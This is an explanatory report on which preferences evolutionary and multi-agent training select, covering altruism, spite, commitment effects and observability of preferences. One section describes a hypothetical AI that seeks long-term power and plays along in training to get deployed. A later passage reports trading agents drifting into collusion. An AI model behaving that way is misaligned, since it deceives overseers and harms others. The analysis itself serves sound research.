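# What preferences multi-agent training selects for, and whether competition makes agents coherent

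## What does it mean to say that training selects preferences?

Multi-agent training is a way of improving artificial agents by having them act in a shared environment, usually a game, where each agent's score depends on what the others do. Developers, or a program they wrote, then keep, copy or adjust the agents according to their scores. Since the 1960s, biologists have used game theory to model a similar process, in which individuals interact, the successful ones leave more offspring, and their traits spread. Economists later asked what happens when the inherited trait is a preference, meaning a ranking of outcomes that guides choice. In many of their models, the preference that spreads is for something other than one's own success.

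Two questions follow for artificial agents. The first is which goals selection favours, whether a high score for oneself, a high or low score for others, or something else. The second is whether selection favours having one consistent goal at all, rather than a bundle of rules and habits that no single goal explains. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because an agent can be perfectly consistent in trying to lower its rivals' scores, and an agent can score well in every game it meets even if its choices fit no goal.

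The usual models of preference evolution give a further reason to keep the questions apart. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that these models assume agents always act rationally on some utility function, which excludes agents who simply commit to a fixed action. When the model includes such agents, altruistic or spiteful maximizers are no longer the only stable result. The standard theorems therefore describe what agents will come to maximize, on the assumption that they maximize something.

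### Games, fitness and preferences

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. In the version used throughout this report, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the player choosing the column.

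| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other does. Here defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to either action. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which earns each player 1. The efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3, the most they can each get by acting alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds a condition that many accounts omit: 3 must exceed 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, or players who met repeatedly could do as well by taking turns exploiting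 each other.

Suppose now that these payoffs decide which agents survive. The game is then the base game, and an agent's payoff in it is its fitness. What the agent acts on is a separate matter. Its subjective preferences are a utility function of its own, and a simple family of such functions adds to the agent's own payoff some multiple α of the other player's:

$$V = \text{own payoff} + \alpha \times \text{other's payoff}$$

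A positive α is altruism, a negative α is spite, and α = 0 is self-interest. At α = 1, the agent values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and either mixed outcome at 5, so it cooperates whatever the other does. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) calls this type "efficient" because it cares about the pair's total. At α = −1, the agent values only its margin over the other player, so it always defects. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so the agent prefers to cooperate only when α is above 2/3.

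None of this changes the payoffs in the table. When the full altruist meets a defector, it cooperates because the two players' payoffs then total 5 instead of 2. This is the best choice given its preferences, but it leaves the altruist with a fitness of zero.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

In classical evolutionary game theory, selection acts directly on behaviour. Each individual carries a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed that selection act instead on the preferences that produce behaviour. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, credit Güth and Yaari's paper with shaping most of the formal work that followed, under the name "indirect evolutionary approach". In this approach, agents with fixed preferences first play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their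 own utility functions. The base game then determines how much fitness they earn from that behaviour. Preferences whose carriers earned more than average become more common, and the process repeats. The models can treat play as settled before selection acts because behaviour adjusts quickly and preferences slowly.

The last step needs a rule for how fast the shares change. The usual one is the replicator dynamics, under which a type grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. If p is the share of altruists in a population, W_A their average fitness and W̄ the average of everyone, then

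$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,\frac{W_A - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}$$

Suppose half of a large population are full altruists and half are self-interested, and members meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Altruists cooperate and average 1.5, while the self-interested defect and average 3, so the overall mean is 2.25. If each type's share is multiplied every generation by its average payoff divided by the overall mean, the altruists shrink from a half to a third, then to 18 per cent, then to 6 per cent. The mean payoff also falls, from 2.25 towards 1, because selection favours the type that does better than the others even when its spread leaves everyone worse off.

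Altruism fails here because a self-interested opponent defects whatever it knows about its partner, so an altruist gains nothing from being known as one. In games where opponents adjust to the preferences they see, a visible preference can work as a commitment, and altruism can succeed.

Economists often skip the dynamics and ask only whether a population can resist invasion. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant does better against residents than residents do against each other, and if any mutant that does equally well against residents does worse against other mutants than a resident would. The second condition makes evolutionary stability stricter than Nash equilibrium. Consider a game that pays 2 each when both players choose S1 and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing S2 is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching alone. But S1 mutants do as well as residents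 against residents and better when they meet each other, so they spread. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

The test is harder to pass for preferences, because two types may have several equilibria between them. Alger and Weibull count a preference as stable only if its carriers get higher payoffs than rare mutants in every equilibrium, and as unstable if some mutant gets higher payoffs than they do in even one, however rare that mutant is. Many preferences meet neither definition. Whether selection "favours" a preference therefore depends on which rivals the model allows and which equilibrium they reach.

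### Three ways of training agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. This mapping is the agent's policy. The environment returns a number, the reward, and training aims at a policy with the highest expected total reward. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a simple method in which no step writes a goal into the network. The agent plays a game to its end, and the training program compares the result with a running average of earlier ones. The program then changes the weights slightly, making the actions just taken more probable if the result beat the average and less probable if it fell short.

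In self-play, an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and nobody has to provide rivals or worked examples. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, were later successes. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, one language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, with a prompt assigning the side. The winning side receives a reward of 1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw, and both results are used to train the same weights. The program keeps a separate running average of rewards for each side because moving first can be an advantage.

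Population-based training comes closest to breeding. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes many training runs that proceed in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, the settings that govern how learning proceeds. The program periodically measures each run's performance. It replaces a lagging run's weights and settings with those of a better run, changes the copied settings at random and resumes training. The measure used to choose which runs to copy can differ from the objective the runs train on between measurements.

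That gap between the two measures gives machine learning its closest counterpart to the indirect approach. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a team game in the video game Quake III Arena. The game gives points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had an internal reward that assigned its own values to those events. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximize its internal reward, while the researchers copied and mutated the internal rewards themselves according to how often each agent's team won. Winning thus served as fitness, and the internal reward served roughly as a subjective preference.

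Agents trained only on whether they won or lost learned nothing, while agents with evolved rewards outperformed both agents with hand-tuned rewards and strong human players. Rewards other than fitness helped here because they came often during a match, which made them easier to learn from than a single result at the end. The economists' models exclude this advantage because their agents already know how to get what they want.

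### What counts as coherence

To ask whether selection favours one consistent goal, we need a definition of consistency. The standard one comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s laid down four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Most of the violations of these axioms described below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

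| Axiom | Requirement | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or holds them equal | Having no ranking, not even a tie, between two more people learning to read and two more living to sixty |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | Preferring car B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety and A to C for its looks |
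| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing every gamble between death and a gain of $10, however small the chance of death |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prize into two options, at the same probability, leaves their order unchanged | Choosing a sure $2,400 over a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 66% chance of $2,400, yet choosing a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400 |

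Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit. In this report, an agent is coherent when its choices fit such a function.

The axioms don't limit what u may reward, so altruists, egoists and spiteful agents with any fixed α can all satisfy them. They also don't require the agent to calculate anything, only that its choices be consistent with the axioms. The common argument that agents ought to satisfy the axioms is that agents that violate them are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off for certain.

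If a machine's preferences are simply whatever it chooses, they are automatically complete whenever it has to choose, so a forced-choice test cannot detect incompleteness. Redescribing the outcomes can also make almost any pattern of choice look coherent. The car buyer's preferences in the table become transitive if "A when compared with B" and "A when compared with C" count as different things to own. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in roughly this way. But if outcomes can be redescribed freely, no behaviour could fail an empirical test of coherence, so a claim that a system is coherent has content only after someone has fixed what the outcomes are.

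### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In the economists' models, the modeller writes down each agent's utility function. Nobody writes one down for a trained network, so an observer has to infer its preferences from its behaviour. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from this problem. It treats reinforcement learning as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that affect its actions and gain influence when those actions bring reward. A "motivation" is a pattern that pushes towards actions expected to bring about some result, which can be as small as closing every bracket in a piece of code. The term serves only to predict outputs from inputs, and does not imply that the network has a goal-like part or a coherent long-term aim.

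Different motivations can earn the same reward. Imagine three agents that have trained only on the prisoner's dilemma and always defect. One is self-interested, one is spiteful with α = −1, and one always picks the second option on the list. Their fitness is identical, so selection on fitness cannot have favored any of them over the others. An experimenter must change the game to tell them apart. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 5 to 2, the self-interested agent will cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate, because cooperating now pays 3. The spiteful agent will still defect, because that puts it 2 points ahead of its partner instead of level. The agent that picks the second option will also still defect, but it will cooperate if the experimenter reverses the order of the options.

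*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of AI that can all be maximally fit in training: one that seeks reward, one that seeks long-term power and plays along in order to be deployed, and one that is a patchwork of narrow habits tuned to the training tasks. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because the three would behave alike in training but could behave very differently once in use. Which one training produces depends on factors other than fitness, such as what the network learned from human text beforehand and which patterns are simplest for it to represent. The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, and suggests that reflection might be the dominant cause of them.

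The claim that training has selected spite, altruism, or a coherent goal is a prediction about how an agent will act in situations that its training did not contain. High scores in the training game are weak evidence for any such claim, because every motivation that survived training led to high scores.

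## Why can altruism or spite win when preferences are visible?

A known altruist gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a self-interested partner's best response is always to defect. In many other games, the best response depends on what the partner will do, so a visible preference can change how others behave. In the hawk-dove game, for example, two players each choose whether to fight for something of value (hawk) or be ready to share it (dove). Two doves get 2 each, two hawks get −1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0. A player therefore does best by fighting a dove and giving way to a hawk.

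When two self-interested players meet, each fights with probability 2/3 in equilibrium and gets an average payoff of 0.67. Alger and Weibull add a few newcomers who like fighting for its own sake and always fight. If self-interested players can see this preference, they give way, because they get 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting back. While the newcomers are rare, they get nearly 4 per encounter, six times the self-interested players' average. As their numbers grow, they meet one another more often, and the resulting fights lower their average payoff. At ten fighters to every three self-interested players, both types average 0.15, and this mix is stable in a model that also allows players who never fight.

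The fighters do well because of a commitment effect. A visible preference ties an agent to behaviour that a self-interested agent would abandon. Other players adjust to that behaviour, and their adjustment can be worth more to the agent than the payoff it gives up. Thomas Schelling described this advantage of binding oneself in 1960.

The effect doesn't depend on biology. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found it in 1987 in a model of two competing firms, whose owners decide what to pay their managers for. Suppose the market price is 15 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 5 to make. If both managers maximize profit, each firm earns 11.1. If one owner visibly bases 60 per cent of the manager's incentive on profit and 40 per cent on sales revenue, that manager produces more and the rival cuts back. The first firm then earns 12.4 and the rival 7.1. But the rival owner's best reply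 is also 60 per cent, and when both owners choose it, each firm earns only 8.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the idea to people who pick an AI agent to act for them. In the paper, users choose between a constrained and an unconstrained AI, and the choice itself works as a commitment device when others can observe it.

### The externality game

The standard worked example of the commitment effect comes from Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*. Two players each choose a number, which can stand for effort, and player i's payoff is

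$$u_i = a_i\,(k\,a_j + m - a_i)$$

The positive number m is the basic return on effort. Multiplying out gives a squared term, which is the amount that effort subtracts from the payoff. The externality parameter k sets how much the partner's effort changes the return on one's own. A positive k describes teammates who make each other's work more productive. For a negative k, Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of people fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other.

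These payoffs are the players' fitness, while each player maximizes its subjective utility, as before:

$$V_i = u_i + \alpha_i\,u_j$$

To find player i's best response, differentiate this utility with respect to its own action and set the result to zero:

$$m + k\,a_j - 2a_i + \alpha_i k\,a_j = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_i = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{k(1+\alpha_i)}{2}\,a_j$$

A player's best response to its partner's effort is a straight line, and α changes only the slope. When k is positive, an altruist responds more strongly than a self-interested player does. When k is negative, a self-interested player cuts back as its partner does more, and a spiteful player cuts back less. At α = −1 the slope is zero, so the player chooses m/2 whatever its partner does.

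Two players with the same α choose the same action, so setting the two actions equal gives

$$a = \frac{m}{2 - k(1+\alpha)}$$

and each earns a(m − (1 − k)a). That payoff is highest at α = 1, where each player gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. Full altruism therefore produces the efficient outcome.

In the table, m = 1 and k is either 0.5 or −0.5. The "other-regarding" player has the stable value of α for each k, which is 1/3 when k = 0.5 and −0.2 when k = −0.5. Where the players differ, the table lists the other-regarding player's action and payoff first.

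| Pair | Actions, k = 0.5 | Payoffs, k = 0.5 | Actions, k = −0.5 | Payoffs, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both self-interested | 0.667 each | 0.444 each | 0.400 each | 0.160 each |
| One other-regarding, one self-interested | 0.727 and 0.682 | 0.446 and 0.465 | 0.421 and 0.395 | 0.161 and 0.156 |
| Both other-regarding | 0.750 each | 0.469 each | 0.417 each | 0.156 each |
| Both full altruists | 1.000 each | 0.500 each | 0.333 each | 0.167 each |

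In the teammates example, a single altruist enters a self-interested population in which everyone works at an effort level of 0.667. If its partner kept to that level, the altruist would work at 0.722 and earn 0.441, slightly less than the 0.444 that the residents earn with one another. But the altruist's extra effort makes the partner's own effort more productive, so the partner raises it to 0.682. The altruist then earns 0.446, more than the residents, so altruism can spread.

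The self-interested partner earns 0.465, even more than the altruist. The altruist still spreads, because almost all self-interested players meet one another and earn only 0.444. It doesn't need to meet other altruists, because it succeeds by changing how self-interested players behave, as Alger and Weibull stress.

In the lake, the spiteful newcomer fishes harder than a self-interested one would. Its partner finds fewer fish and cuts back, which leaves more for the newcomer. The newcomer earns 0.161, compared with 0.156 for its partner and 0.160 for each of two self-interested players. Once selection has made everyone spiteful, nobody cuts back enough to reward the extra effort, and all of them earn 0.156, less than they would if all were self-interested. Selection won't bring self-interest back, because a lone self-interested player among them earns 0.1558, while they earn 0.1563 with one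 another.

### How strong the altruism or spite becomes

To find the stable weight, suppose that everyone in the population has some weight β and a rare newcomer has weight α. The residents respond to the newcomer along a line with slope s = k(1 + β)/2. Whatever α the newcomer has, the outcome lies somewhere on that line, and different values of α lead to different points. The point that gives the newcomer the highest fitness takes into account that the partner's action moves by s for each unit of its own:

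$$m + k\,a_j - 2a_i + s\,k\,a_i = 0$$

The newcomer doesn't calculate this. It maximizes its own utility, so its behaviour satisfies the earlier condition, which has αka_j in place of ska_i. The two conditions agree only when αa_j = sa_i. A population can resist every newcomer only if the most successful newcomer would be just like the residents. Then the two actions are equal, and so α must equal s:

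$$\alpha = \frac{k(1+\alpha)}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

For k between −2 and 1, fitness has a single peak along the residents' line, so a newcomer with any other weight earns less than the residents do. The equality α = s also explains the size of the weight. At k = 0.5, a partner raises its effort by a third of a unit for each unit increase in one's own, so the stable weight on the partner's payoff is a third. Alger shows that in a wide class of games with smooth payoffs, the stable weight must likewise equal the opponent's reaction per unit of change in one's own action.

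This process does not select for the efficient outcome. At k = 0.5, full altruists earn 0.5 with one another, but a self-interested newcomer among them earns 0.510 and spreads. A full altruist among self-interested players earns only 0.429, because it gives up more than it gains from their response. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the stable outcome approaches efficiency only as k approaches 1.

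The result took three papers to complete. Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, so they found that self-interest is stable when k is negative. Bolle (2000), in a comment also titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, allowed negative weights and found that spite is stable in that case. Possajennikov (2000) extended the result to a wider range of k. The formula looks different in some accounts because Bester and Güth made the two weights add up to one, which puts k/2 on the partner's payoff and 1 − k/2 on one's own. Alger and Weibull's survey mistakenly gives k/2 as Possajennikov's value of α.

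The same straight-line responses appear in biological models that don't include preferences. In negotiation models that Alger traces to McNamara, Gasson and Houston, each animal inherits a rule for responding to its partner's last move, and the two take turns adjusting until they settle. A rule with the right slope produces exactly the behaviour of an altruist or a spiteful player in the externality game. In these models, selection acts on how an agent responds to others, and a weight on the other's payoff is one way to produce that response.

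### Almost every game rewards some distortion

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that altruism and spite can succeed beyond this example, in games where players choose from a continuous range of actions. They start with an agent that maximizes its own payoff and add a "disposition" to its utility, which can be almost any smooth distortion of what it wants. The number τ is the disposition's strength. At τ = 0 there is no disposition, and positive and negative values push in opposite directions, as altruism and spite do.

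A small change in τ affects the agent's fitness in two ways:

$$\frac{d\,\text{fitness}}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{da_i}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{d\tau}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the agent's own change in behaviour. It is zero at τ = 0 because the agent is already maximizing its payoff, so a small change in either direction barely lowers it. The second term is the indirect effect, which comes from the opponent's response and need not be zero. For example, if the altruist at k = 0.5 raises its effort by 0.056 while its opponent's effort stays fixed, its payoff falls by 0.003. Half that increase would lower its payoff by only a quarter as much, but would still bring about half the response from the opponent. If the distortion is small enough and in the right direction, the agent therefore gains more from the response than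 it loses from its own change in behaviour.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that the indirect effect is nonzero for almost every combination of game and disposition. The exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a line. When the effect is nonzero, some degree of the disposition does better than none against an opponent that maximizes only its own payoff. A population therefore can't settle on pure payoff maximization under any sufficiently smooth selection process in which fitter types grow faster, provided that every strength of the disposition is present at the start.

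The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit, because more profitable rivals drive out the rest. The theorem undercuts this argument because, when opponents can see and respond to a firm's objective, a firm that aims to maximize profit may not earn the most.

The theorem has two limits that matter for artificial agents. Its proof relies on small changes in action, so it doesn't cover games with only a few possible moves, where a slight distortion of preferences may not change an agent's move. The theorem also rules out pure payoff maximization as the end point for almost any disposition, but it doesn't identify the disposition's direction or strength.

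### Strategic complements and substitutes

The direction depends on how players' actions fit together. Actions are strategic complements if more of one player's action makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. In terms of the payoff function, they are complements when

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j} > 0$$

and substitutes when this quantity is negative. In the externality game it equals k, which also determines whether one player's effort helps or harms the other. Other games separate the two.

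Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give a rule for the direction that keeps them apart. For symmetric games in which each pair of types has a single equilibrium, and under conditions that keep responses moderate, the disposition that survives has the sign of a product of three factors:

- whether a higher action by the opponent raises or lowers one's own payoff;
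- whether the actions are complements or substitutes;
- whether a higher τ makes the agent choose a higher or a lower action.

With altruism, the first and third factors always have the same sign in a symmetric game, because an altruist does more of what helps its partner and less of what harms it. Their product is therefore positive, so only the second factor matters. Complements favour altruism and substitutes favour spite, whether the actions are helpful or harmful. Bester and Güth tied their result to this distinction in a 1994 working paper, and Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, extended the result to a broad class of games.

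The rule is easier to see in two cases where the signs differ. Suppose two neighbours maintain the same flood wall, so each one's work helps the other and leaves the other less to do. A neighbour who visibly doesn't mind the other being flooded does less work, and the other makes up part of the difference, so spite is an advantage. In an arms race, each side's weapons harm the other and also give it a reason to build more. A side that visibly cares about its rival builds fewer weapons, and the rival then needs fewer, which benefits the first side enough to make up for its restraint.

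In the second 2007 paper, Heifetz and colleagues also show where the population ends up. They treat the choice of a type as a game in which the payoff is fitness. Suppose we repeatedly eliminate every type that does worse than some other type against every remaining type. If only one type is left, the population converges to it from any starting mix that includes every type in the allowed range.

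In the externality game, the type that remains is k/(2 − k), as before. At k = 0.5, the most successful weight against self-interested players is 0.263. Against players with that weight it is 0.319, and repeating the step gives 0.330 and then values approaching 1/3. At k = −0.5, the sequence overshoots, going from 0 to −0.273 and back to −0.176 before settling at −0.2. The published proof covers weights from −1 to 1 and values of k strictly between −0.4 and 0.5, so both examples fall just outside it, but the earlier stability result covers them.

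If the rule holds outside the models, agents shaped by different games should differ in predictable ways. Alger and Weibull suggest that a society that lived by hunting big game, where each hunter's effort makes the other hunters' efforts more useful, could sustain more altruism than a society that gathered scarce food from the same ground.

### What these results assume

The models make the strong assumption that each player knows the other's preferences exactly, but repeated play can sometimes substitute for this knowledge. Suppose a self-interested player knows nothing about its altruistic partner, and each player gives the best response to the other's previous action. At k = 0.5, starting from 0.667, the altruist moves to 0.722, the self-interested player to 0.681, the altruist to 0.727 and the self-interested player to 0.682. After two rounds they have practically reached the equilibrium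 in the table. Heifetz and colleagues note that such short-sighted adjustment always converges when each player's best response moves by less than the change that prompted it. Selection would have to score the agents on this settled play rather than on the first few rounds.

The altruist's advantage in that example depends on self-interested players being short-sighted. A self-interested player that foresaw its partner's adjustment could hold its own effort at the altruist's level and collect the same reward. A preference is valuable as a commitment only if agents can't easily get its benefits by pretending to have it.

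The models also assume that every pair plays an equilibrium of the game defined by their preferences, and most require that there be only one equilibrium. Each player therefore gives the best response to the other's known preference, even when that preference evolved because it draws out a response that benefits the player who holds it. The fixed-action players that DiGiovanni and colleagues add to the model can't be influenced this way because they ignore their opponent's preferences.

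The third assumption is that selection has only a narrow family of preferences to work with. In the externality game, that family is a single weight on the partner's payoff. Heifetz and colleagues replace it with a different family for the same base game: agents care only about their own payoff but may misjudge m, the return on their effort. The population then converges to overconfidence, with every agent overestimating m by

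$$\frac{k^2 m}{4 - 2k - k^2}$$

This is positive whether k is positive or negative. An overconfident agent works harder. Its partner responds by working harder too if their actions are complements, or by cutting back if their actions are substitutes. Either response benefits the overconfident agent.

With m = 1 and k = 0.5, overconfident agents choose 0.727 and altruists choose 0.750. At k = −0.5, overconfident agents choose 0.421 and spiteful agents choose 0.417. Selection pushes behaviour in the same direction each time, but whether the cause is altruism, spite or a mistaken belief depends on which family the modeller allowed. If the model allows every possible preference, inefficient outcomes like these are no longer stable, at least in games with finitely many actions.

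## What is selected when preferences are hidden, partly visible or faked?

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya drop the assumptions that preferences are perfectly visible and come from a narrow family. Their model allows every utility function over the game's outcomes and any degree of visibility from none to complete. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh refer economists to this paper on which preferences evolutionary forces might select in AI.

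### A model that allows any preference

Members of a very large population meet at random in pairs and play a symmetric base game with a finite list of actions. A type is a utility function that gives a number to each combination of the player's own action and the partner's. With n actions, a type is a list of n² numbers. It can reward any outcome, such as a high payoff for the player, a low one for the partner, or matching the partner's move, or it can reward nothing at all. An agent that gives every outcome the same number is indifferent, so every action is a best response for it. The proofs rely mostly on such agents.

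Before acting, each player independently sees the other's type with probability p, the observability. (The letter p no longer stands for the share of altruists.) A player that sees nothing responds to the population's average behaviour. Suppose type θ plays b_θ(θ′) when it recognizes type θ′, and b_θ(∅) when it recognizes nobody. Its average fitness is then

$$\Pi_\theta = \sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\pi(\sigma_{\theta\theta'},\,\sigma_{\theta'\theta}), \qquad \sigma_{\theta\theta'} = p\,b_\theta(\theta') + (1-p)\,b_\theta(\varnothing)$$

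Here μ(θ′) is the share of type θ′ in the population and π is the base game's payoff. By the second equation, partial observability makes an agent behave, on average, like a player who mixes its two responses in the proportions p and 1 − p.

A configuration consists of the shares μ and the behaviour b, which must be an equilibrium given everyone's preferences. It is stable if all its types earn the same and no small group of newcomers, whatever their utility function, can earn more than the residents in any equilibrium that might follow their arrival. The only equilibria that count are those in which the residents go on treating one another as they did before, or nearly so when p is below 1.

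### The secret handshake

When p = 1, a stable outcome must be efficient. The reason comes from an argument in biology that Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called the secret handshake. Robson imagined a mutant that carries a signal that doesn't reduce its fitness and checks whether its opponent carries it too. The mutant behaves like everyone else against opponents without the signal, but plays a better strategy against fellow mutants.

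Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Everyone currently chooses B, which is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches alone is worse off. Then indifferent agents enter and make up 1 per cent of the population. They choose B with residents and A with each other, which their preferences permit because they don't care either way. An entrant earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 on average, while a resident earns 1. The entrants' advantage grows with their share of the population. At 10 per cent, an entrant earns 1.10 on average and a resident still earns 1.

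In the model of Dekel and colleagues the handshake isn't secret, because residents see exactly whom they face. They have no reason to act on it, however. Their preferences are about actions and not about who performs them, and an entrant acts towards them just as another resident would. (DiGiovanni and colleagues find that the handshake can fail once complex preferences carry a cost.)

If everyone already plays A, entrants can't improve on it. An efficient strict equilibrium like this one is stable at every level of observability, because entrants who deviate from it earn less against residents and can't earn more among themselves.

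The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because its efficient outcome is not an equilibrium. Full altruists can't sustain cooperation there, since they cooperate with defectors too. Agents can sustain it if they assign a utility of 0 to cooperating with a defector and 1 to each of the other three outcomes. They are willing to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but they defect if there is any chance that the partner will defect. If such agents see one another's preferences and cooperate, an entrant that always defects gets 1 from them instead of 5. They also defect against an entrant that defects only occasionally. No entrant earns more than 3, so cooperation is stable when p = 1.

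Some games have no stable outcome even when all preferences are visible. One example comes from raising the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 8, which breaks the condition that mutual cooperation must beat taking turns at exploitation. Two players who act alike now do best when each cooperates three times in four, for an average of 3.25. By the handshake argument, every resident type must play this mixture with its own kind, and an agent is willing to mix only if both actions are equally good to it. An indifferent entrant can play the same mixture against residents. The residents are then willing to always cooperate with the entrant, and in that equilibrium the entrant earns 4.25. So every configuration, efficient or inefficient, is open to invasion.

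The handshake changes how to read the earlier results on altruism and spite. In the externality game, moderate altruists resist invasion by agents that put any other weight on their partner's payoff, but they fall short of the efficient outcome. That shortfall makes them vulnerable once indifferent types can also enter. Dekel and colleagues therefore conclude that efficiency drives selection when preferences are fully visible, and that narrower models produce altruism or spite because of the limited set of preferences they allow. Their theorem identifies an outcome but leaves the preferences behind it largely open. In the coordination game, a population that plays A could consist of agents that want a high payoff, agents that want their partner to have one, or agents that simply like A.

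### When nobody can see anyone's preferences

At p = 0, opponents cannot detect a change in an agent's preferences, so the change alters only that agent's own behaviour. Of the two effects that Heifetz and colleagues separated, the commitment effect disappears and the direct effect remains. No disposition can then do better than best-responding to what the others are doing.

Dekel and colleagues show that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and every strict equilibrium is stable, whether or not it is efficient. If overall play were not a Nash equilibrium, some action would earn more than the average, and an entrant who preferred that action would spread. In the coordination game, everyone choosing B is now stable. Entrants can't tell one another from residents, so they would have to choose A with everyone and would nearly always get nothing.

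Two earlier papers reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), Ok and Vega-Redondo studied a society that divides into subgroups for play. They found that when there are many subgroups, agents who care only about their own payoff can resist small invasions in nearly every standard environment. In many environments, they also prevail whatever mix of types the population starts with. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Ely and Yilankaya proved that selection on fitness forces overall play to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, whatever preferences produce that play.

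The second result constrains behaviour, so it does not distinguish between preferences that lead to the same actions. In a population of defectors playing the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with weight α on its partner's payoff values defection at 1 + α and cooperation at 5α. It defects whenever α is below 1/4, so mild altruists, egoists and agents of any degree of spite all earn the same. When preferences are hidden, selection favours self-interest only in the sense that no other preference earns more. A spiteful type can spread through such a population by chance, without earning less than the others, until the game changes.

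All of this assumes that agents have correct beliefs about how others play. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) shows how much that assumption matters with a two-player game. The first player can stop, which gives it 1 and its partner 0, or pass. The second player can then stop, which gives it 2 and the first player 0, or pass. If the second player passes, the first player chooses either 3 for itself and 1 for its partner, or 2 for itself and 4 for its partner.

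Altruists in this model maximize the pair's total, so they pass at every turn and finish by choosing 2 and 4. The self-interested agents start out believing that others are unlikely to pass, so they stop at the first opportunity. Agents see only the moves that happen, so a first player who stops at once never learns what its partner would have done, and a second player who stops never learns how generous the last move would have been. Their beliefs can stay wrong indefinitely because nothing they see contradicts them. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

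Let q be the share of altruists, and let each agent play both roles equally often. Altruists then average 3q and self-interested agents 0.5 + q, so the altruists' share grows once it exceeds a quarter. At one half, altruists average 1.5 and self-interested agents 1. The altruists' success depends on self-interested agents not knowing that, as second player, they would get 4 instead of 2 by passing to an altruist. They would learn this from a few experiments.

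Learning algorithms can have the same blind spot. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on reinforcement-learning programs that trade in a simulated market. Random noise sometimes makes aggressive trading do badly, so the programs stop trying it and all settle into cautious trading that amounts to collusion. They never test whether aggressive trading would now be profitable.

### Rare glimpses and unreliable ones

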